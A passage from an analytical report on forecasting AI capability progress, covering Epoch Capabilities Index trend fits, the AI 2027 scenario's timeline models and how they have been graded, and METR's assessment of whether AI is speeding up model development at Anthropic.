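| 6 months | 7.0 points | 7.4 points | 7.4 points |
| 5 years | 70 points | 105 points | 140 points |
| 10 years | 140 points | 280 points | Infinite |

After six months the forecasts differ by 0.4 points, far less than the uncertainty in a single model's score, so any of them would predict next spring's scores about equally well. But a forecast for 2036 would depend almost entirely on the choice of curve, and the test is little help in choosing one.

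The test also benefits from hindsight. Each fit used only earlier scores, but the researchers chose the eight shapes in 2026, when they knew that reasoning models had mattered. In June 2024 no forecaster could have drawn a separate line for reasoning models, because none had come out yet. The success of the split is good evidence that the pace changed, but much weaker evidence that someone using this method would have predicted the change.

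The eight curves also did not include an S-curve or any other curve that levels off gradually at a ceiling, though two could in principle have shown a slower pace after a break. The study compared constant growth with faster growth and did not test the ceiling proposed by Ge and colleagues.

### Did reasoning models cause the break?

The dates don't fit perfectly. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. Ho and colleagues also placed the break in April 2024 and found that progress was 1.95 times as fast afterwards.

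When they ran their method on artificial data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. The historical break also fell just short of the doubling they had set as the threshold for detection. They consider the method useful for flagging a possible change that other evidence should then confirm. The April 2026 study provides some of that evidence.

Progress in non-reasoning models seems to have sped up as well. Between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and GPT-4.5 a year later, the best score by a non-reasoning model rose 11 points, from 126.5 to 137.6. That is closer to the 14 points a year for reasoning models than to the 6 that Epoch AI gives for non-reasoning models over the whole period. The 6-point rate is low partly because GPT-4 was so far ahead that later models took a year to beat its score. The one-year comparison depends on uncertain scores, and the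 interval for Claude 3 Opus alone covers almost seven points, but it suggests that reasoning was not the only cause of the acceleration.

Epoch AI acknowledges that its two groups are not cleanly separate. Within the same few months, developers began using more computing power when models answer questions, relying more on reinforcement learning, and training models to write out their reasoning. The scores show that progress accelerated in 2024, but not how much each change contributed.

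### The forecast for October 2028

Ho and colleagues used an earlier version of the scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The frontier had been rising by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Extending that trend put the frontier at about 4.4 units by October 2028. They described the three-year gain as equal to three jumps the size of the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

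To make the result easier to picture, they converted it into a time horizon. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models in METR's data and checked it on the rest, where it accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The conversion, for a score C, is

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69·C − 4.58)

This gives three hours for GPT-5, the same as METR's corrected estimate. The reported figure for October 2028 is 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

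Those weeks appear to be calendar weeks of 168 hours, so the tasks in the forecast are longer than they sound. At 0.45 units a year, GPT-5's score would rise to 4.0 in three years. The formula converts that score to about 440 hours, which is 2.6 weeks only if each week has 168 hours. METR's working month has 167 hours, so the forecast is for tasks that would take a person about 17 months of full-time work, with a range of 2.6 to 30 months. The central figure of 17 months is less certain than it looks, because the formula gives about 11 months for a score of 4.4.

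The upper end of the interval comes from the same formula, with a slope of 0.67 units a year. The interval therefore reflects only uncertainty about the slope. It doesn't account for a possible change in the trend or for errors in the conversion, which the forecast extrapolates to tasks hundreds of times longer than those GPT-5 could complete.

Ho and colleagues tested the method on a date when the trend did change. They deliberately chose September 2024, just before reasoning models arrived, as the hardest moment for such a forecast. A straight line fitted to the data available then would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, which is a fairly good result given that difficulty.

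If training compute grows more slowly, extrapolating the trend could instead overestimate future scores. They estimated that if developers stopped increasing training compute, better algorithms alone would raise scores by about 0.3 units a year (with a range of roughly 0.1 to 0.5), a little over half the measured pace.

### The scores since

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on the old scale and 20 points apart on the current one, so one old unit equals about 24 points. The conversion is approximate because Epoch AI has since changed its statistical method and added benchmarks, but it puts o3 within half a point of its current score. Converted to the current scale, the forecast for October 2028 is an ECI of about 192, and the forecast line reaches 164 in early September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 167, which puts the frontier almost three months ahead of the forecast.

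Epoch AI's September update allows a stricter check because it includes a new forecast made just before Astra's release. The researchers fitted a line to the 13 reasoning models that had set records up to June 2026 and calculated a 90% range for the next one. For 3 September, when OpenAI began rolling out Astra, the line gave a score of 165.3, with a range of 162.0 to 170.8. Astra scored less than two points above the line, well inside the range.

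A week earlier, a comparison with the same line would have seemed to show a slowdown. No model in the data had beaten Fable 5 since June, though Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both came within 1.5 points of it. By late August the frontier was 2.5 points, or about two months, behind the trend, and then a single release put it ahead.

The relationship between the index and METR's time horizon has also stayed roughly constant. Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, the horizon grew from about three hours to a reported 40, or 3.7 doublings, while the ECI rose by 17 points. The ECI therefore rose about 4.6 points per doubling, close to the 5 that Epoch AI found when it launched the index. The two horizons come from different suites of tasks, so the agreement may be partly luck.

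The line gives 169.9 for the end of 2026, slightly above the 169 that Cotra predicted in January. A newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, could test the line sooner. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) dates its launch to 17 November, for which the line gives 168.2. If the model sets a record, its score should fall between about 165 and 174. OpenAI reports that it scored 5.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, but nobody can convert that gain into ECI points without knowing the test's difficulty and discrimination.

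## The AI 2027 scenario and how it has been graded

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a story of what the world might be like from mid-2025 to the end of 2027, whereas a fitted curve gives only a score for each future date. The AI Futures Project, headed by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario on 3 April 2025, with enough dates and numbers for people to check it.

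AI 2027 follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. In mid-2025, AI companies advertise agents as personal assistants that can order a burrito or add up a spreadsheet. These agents bungle many tasks and few people use them, but more specialised agents begin to change programming. By late 2025 OpenBrain has a model that is great at helping with AI research, and its rivals are three to nine months behind. The section on early 2026 is titled "Coding Automation". In mid-2026 the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together. By the end of 2026 the leading company has annualised revenue of $55 billion, and AI makes the software side of AI research 1.9 times as fast. In March 2027 AI can take over all of OpenBrain's coding. Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, follows before the end of the year.

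The authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but their median forecasts were later. Many readers took 2027 for the median. The median can fall after the most likely year because the later years together can hold more of the probability. Lifland's median for full coding automation was 2030. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of an AI safety podcast, he explained that the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing.

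### The timeline model

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder". Such an AI could do any coding task the company's best engineer can, 30 times as fast. With 5% of its computing power, the company could also run 30 copies of the AI for every human research engineer it has.

The simpler of their two methods extrapolates METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate. It starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need to handle real projects that take the best engineers about six months. He raised this to ten years on METR's scale, because METR's tasks are tidier and the people it timed are slower. His 80% range ran from one month to 1,200 years.

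He gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay constant and a 45% chance that growth would be superexponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last. He gave the remaining 10% to the possibility that each doubling would take 10% longer than the last.

If the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, n doublings take

d · (1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

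With a first doubling of four months and r = 0.9, ten doublings take

4 · (1 − 0.9^10) / 0.1 ≈ 26 months

Ten doublings at a constant four months each would take 40 months. If the first took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the total would approach 40 months but never exceed it, however many doublings there were.

The same formula works for Lifland's median values. Ten working years are 20,000 hours, or 80,000 times 15 minutes, which is 16.3 doublings. Starting in March 2025 with a first doubling of 4.5 months gives these dates:

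| Each doubling takes | Lifland's probability | Time for 16.3 doublings | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% less time than the last | 45% | 37 months | Spring 2028 |
| The same time | 45% | 73 months | Spring 2031 |
| 10% more time than the last | 10% | 168 months | Early 2039 |

The full simulation draws each value from a range and lets AI speed up research along the way. With Lifland's values, its median was August 2027. The other method, which gave December 2028, starts from the date when AI saturates RE-Bench and adds the months needed to close the remaining gaps, such as handling large codebases or working without feedback. Lifland trusted this method more, although most of the gap sizes were intuitive guesses. For working without feedback, he guessed six months, with a range of 0.8 to 45, while professional forecasters at FutureSearch guessed 18 months.

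### Whether the data or the curve sets the date

In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, the pseudonymous writer titotal mainly objects that the shape of the model's curve, rather than the data, drives its forecast date.

The model's superexponential forecast depends very little on the time horizon METR measured. If METR had found a horizon of 15 seconds for Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of 15 minutes, the superhuman coder would arrive 27 months later on the constant curve, but only about four months later on the superexponential curve. No starting value, however low, could push the superexponential date past December 2028, because that curve reaches infinity 45 months after it starts.

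Lifland replies that the two inputs are linked. If AI could manage only 15-second tasks, he would also give a lower probability to superexponential growth, because the arguments for it are stronger at long horizons. That is reasonable, but it makes the forecast date depend on his judgement of when growth becomes superexponential.

He and Jurkovic had two reasons to expect the trend to bend upward. The time horizons METR measured had grown faster since 2024, though they noted that there were few data points. They also thought that, for people, going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks is a smaller step than going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks, because someone who can plan a month of work already has most of the skills needed to plan two months.

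The AI Futures Project has also argued that if AI will one day outperform people at tasks of every length, the horizon must become infinite at a finite date. A physicist commenting on this called superexponential curves "unphysical". That objection is weaker here than it would be for a physical quantity, since an infinite horizon means only that AI keeps succeeding however long the task is. But the project's argument would hold equally well if the horizon doubled at a constant pace until it reached several years and then jumped to infinity, so it doesn't support a 10% reduction in doubling time with each doubling, or any other gradual acceleration.

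In their reply, the authors agreed that parts of their explanation had been unclear. They had not made clear, for example, that even the "exponential" case speeds up once AI automates some of the research. They awarded titotal $500 for pointing out errors, but still thought it better to include a best guess for each important factor than to leave the factor out.

They had already revised the model in May 2025, after suggestions from another critic, Peter Johnson. The largest change took better account of diminishing returns to research and made the median of the time-horizon method 13 months later. Another change made superexponential growth less likely at short horizons and more likely at long ones, which added five months. Altogether, the median moved from August 2027 to February 2029. In December they disclosed a programming error that had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research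 on the way to a superhuman coder. In their example, a speed-up that should have been 1.87 came out as 3.06. The error had made the model's date about nine months too early.

A new model in December 2025 was still sensitive to the curve's shape. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing only the setting for superexponential growth could move the model's forecast for full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters, compared with the new model's 33. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project was calling its reliance on time horizons a huge weakness, partly because people disagree so strongly about the shape of the curve, and it added two other methods.

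### The grades

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (early 2026) compares the group's own scenario with what happened. It estimates a pace of progress for each quantitative prediction. If the scenario has a quantity reaching some level in six months and it takes nine, the pace is 67%. The paper puts the overall pace for 2025 at roughly 65%.

| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
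| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion by the end of 2025 | About $20 billion |

Of these, only revenue was ahead of the scenario. According to an author's reply to Second Thoughts, it later moved further ahead. SWE-bench Verified fell furthest short, with its score rising from 72% by about a fifth as much as expected.

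The overall figure depends on the averaging method. The authors averaged within categories such as compute and revenue, then across the categories, and got 58% to 66%. Averaging the individual predictions directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The authors preferred the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, which they consider less central than capabilities.

The score for time horizons depends on the line used for comparison. METR's 80% horizon had grown at 104% of the pace in a typical April 2025 model run where the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. It had grown at only 66% of the pace shown by the line in the originally published graph, which contained an error.

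The lowest score, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI software research. It mostly reflects too high an estimate of the speed-up at the start of 2025, rather than a lack of growth during the year. The AI Futures Project wrote the scenario before seeing METR's experiment, in which programmers took longer with early-2025 AI tools than without them. It explains that it later lowered its estimate for the start of 2025, so its new estimate for the end of the year was close to its old one for the start.

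An outside assessment, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), was more positive. It found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released on 29 September, scored 82% on SWE-bench Verified and 62% on a revised version of OSWorld. The scenario had predicted 85% and 65% by August, so the post concluded that progress was behind the scenario by "weeks, not months". Readers objected that the OSWorld tasks had changed and that the 82% relied on choosing among several attempts at each problem. They also pointed out that the forecasts covered only four or five months. A one-month delay over that period is a slowdown of 20% or more.

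Most of AI 2027's qualitative predictions for 2025 came true. Computer-using agents appeared and struggled to find users, while Anthropic's coding agent was earning more than $500 million a year by September. Some of these predictions were easy, and the authors admit that one, about how companies train models to follow a written specification, already described the AI of April 2025. They were wrong about how far ahead the leading company would be, and later put the gap between the top American companies at no more than two months. AI helped a good deal with coding but much less with the rest of AI research.

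In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and Kokotajlo used about 75% for his own forecast. They considered the scenario's section on early 2026 very accurate, because coding automation had arrived much as described. They considered the mid-2026 section less accurate, because China had apparently not merged its AI projects, though Chinese models were about as far behind as predicted. The scenario's biggest numerical error was in how much the public would care about AI.

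The rise from 65% to between 70% and 90% doesn't prove that AI sped up. The August figure no longer includes the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the poor result on SWE-bench Verified, or the compute predictions for late 2025. The rise is also no larger than the difference between the two averages of the February results.

### What a percentage of the pace can show

Converting a pace into a date is simple. The scenario has 21 months between publication and January 2027, when the rapid advance to superintelligence begins, and 33 months to the end of that advance. Dividing both by the pace gives new dates:

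| Pace | Advance begins | Advance ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 58% | April 2028 | January 2030 |
| 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | Spring 2028 |

This measure of pace is useful to someone who already accepts the scenario and wants to know how far behind schedule it is. It also rules out some possibilities, such as a stall in AI progress in 2025, which would have put the pace near zero.

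Good grades for the scenario's early years are poor evidence that its later chapters will happen at all. One reader of *Checking in on AI-2027* expected roughly the same technical progress as the scenario until the start of 2027. His expectations diverged from it at the point where AI begins to do AI research with little need for people. Both forecasts would predict similar scores until then, so good grades for 2025 and 2026 support them equally.

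The calculation also assumes that AI stays behind the scenario by the same proportion, but the scenario speeds up, so a good grade can quickly become out of date. In February 2026, for example, the time horizon was at 104% of the required pace. In the same model run, the 80% horizon reaches about 120 hours, or three working weeks, by the end of the year. The best 50% horizon reported this autumn was about 40 hours, and 80% horizons have usually been four to ten times shorter, so the best 80% horizon is now perhaps four to ten hours. Reaching 120 hours by December would take another four or five doublings.

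In February, the authors put the start of the advance in mid-2028, about half a year later than the table gives for 65%. Their date was later because, besides the pace, they accounted for slower expected growth in spending on compute and the number of researchers. They also doubted that anyone could be highly confident by the end of 2026 about whether the advance would begin in 2027.

### How the authors' own dates moved

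The milestone in the later forecasts is an automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone is slightly less demanding than a superhuman coder.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | AGI (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
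| Around January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

In 2025 the forecasters moved their dates later, mostly to correct their own earlier work. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that the new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one, mainly because it handled the automation of AI research better. Lifland's personal forecast moved less because he had already added time for mistakes he hadn't found. The change is therefore weak evidence about whether AI itself had progressed more slowly than expected.

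New evidence played a larger part in the revisions made in 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's forecast date more than a year earlier and estimated that METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months.

In August the authors added forecasts from company revenue and from coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolated uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20:

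5 · ln((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) / ln 2 ≈ 21 months

That gives May 2028. The fuller versions of all three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him more confident. The methods are not fully independent checks, because he chose the inputs for each. The authors acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards numbers that confirmed their existing views.

The largest change in forecasts came on 10 November, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. A company with such a system would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the update's most bullish author, had previously given this a 50% chance before 2029. The main reason for the change was METR's report on Anthropic, from which Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was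 speeding up AI progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. They put this five months ahead of the scenario.

The scenario's speed-up of 1.9 by the end of 2026 covers only software research, so it isn't directly comparable with a total speed-up of 1.7. If software accounts for half of AI progress, as the April 2025 model assumed, making software research 1.9 times as fast makes overall progress only 1.45 times as fast. For overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast, software research would have to go 2.4 times as fast. So reality was now ahead of the scenario on the measure that had scored 17% in February.

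In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 by November at less than 4%. The authors then kept only the simulated futures that matched that speed-up, and in half of those the superhuman AI researcher arrives by February 2027. But a result so unlikely under the model is also a reason to doubt the model, and the remaining simulations share its other assumptions. The authors looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion. They also tried simpler extrapolations. Most gave dates in the second half of 2027, but one based on employees' own reports of their uplift gave mid-2028.

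Others changed their views less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argued that data from inside OpenAI show much slower growth on real research tasks than the AI 2027 curve requires.

METR estimated that Anthropic's progress was about twice as fast as before, with roughly 80% of the increase due to AI, but it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. If progress were 1.3 times as fast and AI's share of the increase were the same, AI would have sped it up by a factor of about 1.24, slightly more than the 1.2 that the AI Futures Project used in one of its calculations for May.

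## METR's assessment of whether AI is speeding up AI development at Anthropic

Most of the curves in the earlier sections extrapolate from a period when people did most of the research. Until about 2025, human researchers chose the experiments, wrote most of the code and trained the next model. Extending a line fitted to those years means assuming that research will continue at a similar speed. If AI now does a growing share of the work and speeds it up, the line will underestimate progress. For example, if an index has been gaining 10 points a year, extending the line gives a gain of 30 points over the next three years. If research has doubled in speed, the gain will be 60 points, and it will be larger still if each gain makes research faster.

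### The feedback loop

Better AI can make research faster, and faster research produces better AI. Whether this loop keeps itself going depends on two numbers. Let s be the factor by which one step up in AI capability speeds up research, and let d be the factor by which the next step takes more research than the last, since the easy ideas run out first. With the same staff and the same chips, each step takes

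d / s

times as long as the one before. If s is larger than d, the steps come faster and faster. If s is smaller, they slow down, even though AI is helping. With s = 1.3 and a first step of 12 months, the next two steps take about 11 and 10 months if d is 1.2, but about 14 and 16 months if d is 1.5. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham wrote a note for METR in July 2026 about a new paper that models whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself.

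A company's progress can speed up even if the loop doesn't run by itself. AI companies add staff and chips every year, which has so far made up for the rising difficulty. Help from AI adds to this, so it can speed up progress for some time even if s is smaller than d. To find out whether the loop runs by itself, a company would have to stop adding staff and chips and see whether progress still accelerated.

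A shortage of chips also keeps s low, because faster researchers still have to wait for their experiments to run. Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's time-horizon paper, uses a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of AI R&D = L^0.55 · C^0.45

Here L is how many times faster the researchers do their own work, and C is how many times more computing power they have. If C stays the same, doubling the speed of R&D requires L = 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5. The exponents are a judgement, but they show why a company whose researchers work twice as fast may improve its models much less than twice as fast.

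### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to investigate how much AI was speeding up AI development there, and published their assessment on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and included about 15 interviews. METR accepted no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

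Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* lists what the data included: benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, staff numbers, lines of code, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors.) Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it relied on the scores in Anthropic's records.

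Its main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which adds Anthropic's own tests and unreleased models. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of how Anthropic uses the index, says the AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link the internal tests to the public ones, so an AECI score can't be compared directly with a score on Epoch's scale. To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits a line with one bend and divides the slope after the bend by the slope before it.

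METR dated an acceleration in Anthropic's benchmark scores to October 2025 and found that they had since risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had made about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

METR's overall judgement also drew on evidence it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

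METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes progress 1.8 times as fast if its effect adds to those of the other causes, or 1.7 times if the effects multiply.

This was more than METR would have expected. In a text reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR explains that a clear acceleration would be surprising because research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute. Without faster growth in compute, something else would have had to grow remarkably fast.

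METR's full report was about 100 pages long before Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. METR could disclose where the redactions mattered for its conclusions, but not what they covered. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

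METR writes that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to put it together, so publishing all of it would not have settled the disagreement. The AECI is the main result that outsiders can examine, but they can't reproduce it without Anthropic's internal tests.

### How the slope depends on the analysis

The ratio of 1.9 changes considerably with METR's choices:

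| Analysis | Slope after the bend divided by slope before |
| --- | --- |
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Anthropic's earlier figure, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 |
| Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The confidence interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out uncertainty from the choice of models and the assumptions behind the scale, which matter at least as much.

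The range in the third row is wide because the scale has no natural unit, and the assumed spread of task difficulty stretches some parts of it and squeezes others. If a point near the top represented only 60% as much progress as a point lower down, the ratio of 1.9 would fall to about 1.1. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives METR tried fit the data about equally well, so the scores don't show which is right. But all the alternatives gave a ratio above 1, so the evidence that Anthropic sped up is stronger than the evidence that it doubled its pace.

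METR suggested two explanations for the drop to 1.4 in the last row. The first is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. That would make its progress before the bend look slower than it was, so 1.9 would exaggerate the acceleration. The second is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. In that case, the rivals' scores partly reflect this tuning, and the figure for Anthropic alone may be a better guide to its progress.

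Unreleased models also complicate the choice of dates, because a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it. If METR had dated older models by their public release and newer ones by their first use inside Anthropic, recent progress would have looked faster than it was. METR could avoid this by dating every model from the day it became available to most Anthropic employees.

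### One large jump or a lasting change

People were already arguing about the AECI in April 2026, when Anthropic published scores for Claude Mythos Preview in the model's system card, the document that describes a model's abilities and risks. Mythos was roughly four to six months ahead of Anthropic's previous trend, which some readers took as the start of an acceleration. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was on the old trend line.

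One possible explanation was that Mythos was a much larger model than those in the Opus series. Training a larger model can raise the best score once, without making later progress any faster. A line with a bend can easily mistake such a jump for a steeper slope. Suppose the index gains 10 points a year and a single large model then adds 5 more. Half a year after the bend, the total gain is

5 + 5 = 10 points

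which is twice the old rate. If progress then continues at the old pace, the gain a full year after the bend is 15 points, only 1.5 times the old rate. So a single jump should produce a ratio that shrinks as new models arrive, whereas a lasting change would keep it up.

The ratio rose instead. Anthropic had given 1.7 in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express lists three, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 between August and September, and Model 4 between September and October. Zvi thinks one could still have argued for a single jump at Mythos from the released models alone, but that these additional results rule it out.

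The three models make a single jump much less likely, but they are not much data. They were trained within a few months of each other and may share one improvement in method that Anthropic won't be able to repeat.

### Catching up with OpenAI

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist explains the same bend differently. Looking at each company separately, nostalgebraist finds that the 2024 acceleration in Epoch's index was an acceleration at OpenAI. Anthropic's scores show no such change in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025, which is visible in Epoch's public index without any internal data.

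So each company sped up once, by a factor of about two. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration after the one from reasoning models, the frontier should now be moving at about four times its original pace, but it is not. nostalgebraist asks why the acceleration at Anthropic shouldn't be the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, appearing there a year later than at OpenAI.

The public record fits this well, since GPT-6 Astra was close to the existing trend line for reasoning models and METR's time horizon has reportedly kept doubling at about its 2024–2025 pace. OpenAI's researchers also use AI agents heavily, so if such help had doubled the pace at Anthropic, one would expect some sign of a second acceleration at OpenAI too.

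An industry's growth can also appear to speed up when a faster-growing company takes the lead, even if neither company's growth rate changes. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd describes this effect in revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the growth rate of total revenue rose towards tenfold as Anthropic's share increased.

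METR accepts part of the objection. It thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI's share grew afterwards. The 80% applies only to October 2026. Public scores also can't rule out an acceleration in unreleased models.

More data should help to distinguish between the two explanations. If Anthropic was catching up, its scores should rise steadily at about the new pace from now on. If AI is increasingly speeding up the research, the scores should continue to accelerate. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have risen further recently, but outsiders can't see how strong this evidence is. The increase from 1.7 to 1.9 also suggests acceleration, but it is much smaller than the uncertainty in either figure.

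METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, or that its scores may have understated that progress. Either would also inflate the ratio. If the true pace before the bend was 25% higher than measured, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to 1.5.

### Spending, hiring and the choice of tasks

Higher spending could also explain the acceleration. METR found that Anthropic's training compute kept growing, but not fast enough to account for it. But the company could still have spent more on staff, data or experiments. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speedup, and Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much was due to AI.

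By Greenblatt's formula, hiring alone is unlikely to explain a doubling. If compute had stayed on its earlier trend, Anthropic would have needed about 3.5 times as much research labour as its previous growth would have provided. Even that figure assumes that adding people helps as much as speeding up existing staff, but new people also need time to learn the work and coordinate. Hiring and AI together could easily have produced the doubling, and METR's 80% is its subjective estimate of how to divide the credit. METR saw staffing data that could support such an estimate, but readers can't check it.

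The conclusion is also limited because the AECI covers tasks whose results a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned the acceleration might not extend to messier work that is harder to define. If models have improved less at choosing a research direction, the feedback loop is weaker than the benchmark scores suggest.

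METR adds that the AECI has sometimes understated growth in AI's effects outside the tests, so it could overstate or understate that growth. METR therefore limited its conclusion of a twofold pace to well-specified tasks.

### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than METR estimates. In informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji, their average answer in October was that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

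METR gave these votes very little weight. People had answered them quickly, and a person's productivity isn't the speed of the whole company. One researcher said that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, whereas they now try far more of them. The extra experiments still need chips, and many will lead nowhere. Even if all researchers really worked 12 times as fast, Greenblatt's formula would give a speedup of only

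12^0.55 ≈ 3.9

That is still well above METR's central estimate, so either the employees overestimate their gains or other parts of the research slow them down more than the formula accounts for.

People are poor judges of such gains. In METR's experiment, early-2025 tools slowed programmers down by about 20%, but the programmers thought they had become about 20% faster. Many of them were not used to the tools, so the error at Anthropic may be smaller or different. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey that had too few respondents and too coarse questions to support the report's conclusion.

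Kwa tried to avoid self-reports by using code. Anthropic had reported that its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Code is only part of research, so he used a standard formula from economics in which output depends on code and on everything else a researcher does:

output = code^β · other work^(1 − β)

The exponent β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa took to be about half. If AI helps with nothing except code, an eightfold increase in code raises output by

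8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The result hardly depends on how easily code can replace other work. If code is a poor replacement, more of it is of little use without more thinking, so researchers would move time from coding to thinking. To write eight times as much code in less time, they would need AI to make coding about 23 times as fast. The extra time for thinking makes up for the lower value of the code, and their output still rises about 2.75-fold.

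The more serious doubt is whether a line of code is still as valuable as it was. AI may write longer code for the same job, and people may ask it for programs they wouldn't have bothered to write themselves. In METR's experiment, AI-assisted work contained roughly 1.8 times as many lines, though the estimate is very uncertain. Correcting for the extra length leaves about 4.4 times as much code, and Kwa's more detailed model then gives a gain of about two. His best guess for the gain from coding agents was 2.5, though his colleagues at METR disagreed with some of his assumptions.

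Greenblatt's formula converts Kwa's figure of 2.8 into an R&D speedup of about 1.8, and his best guess of 2.5 into about 1.7. METR's assessment implies almost the same contribution from AI. The agreement is partly luck, since Kwa used data from the spring and METR's estimate is for October. Still, it shows that eight times as much code, or a claim of twelvefold productivity, can be consistent with a company improving its models only about twice as fast.

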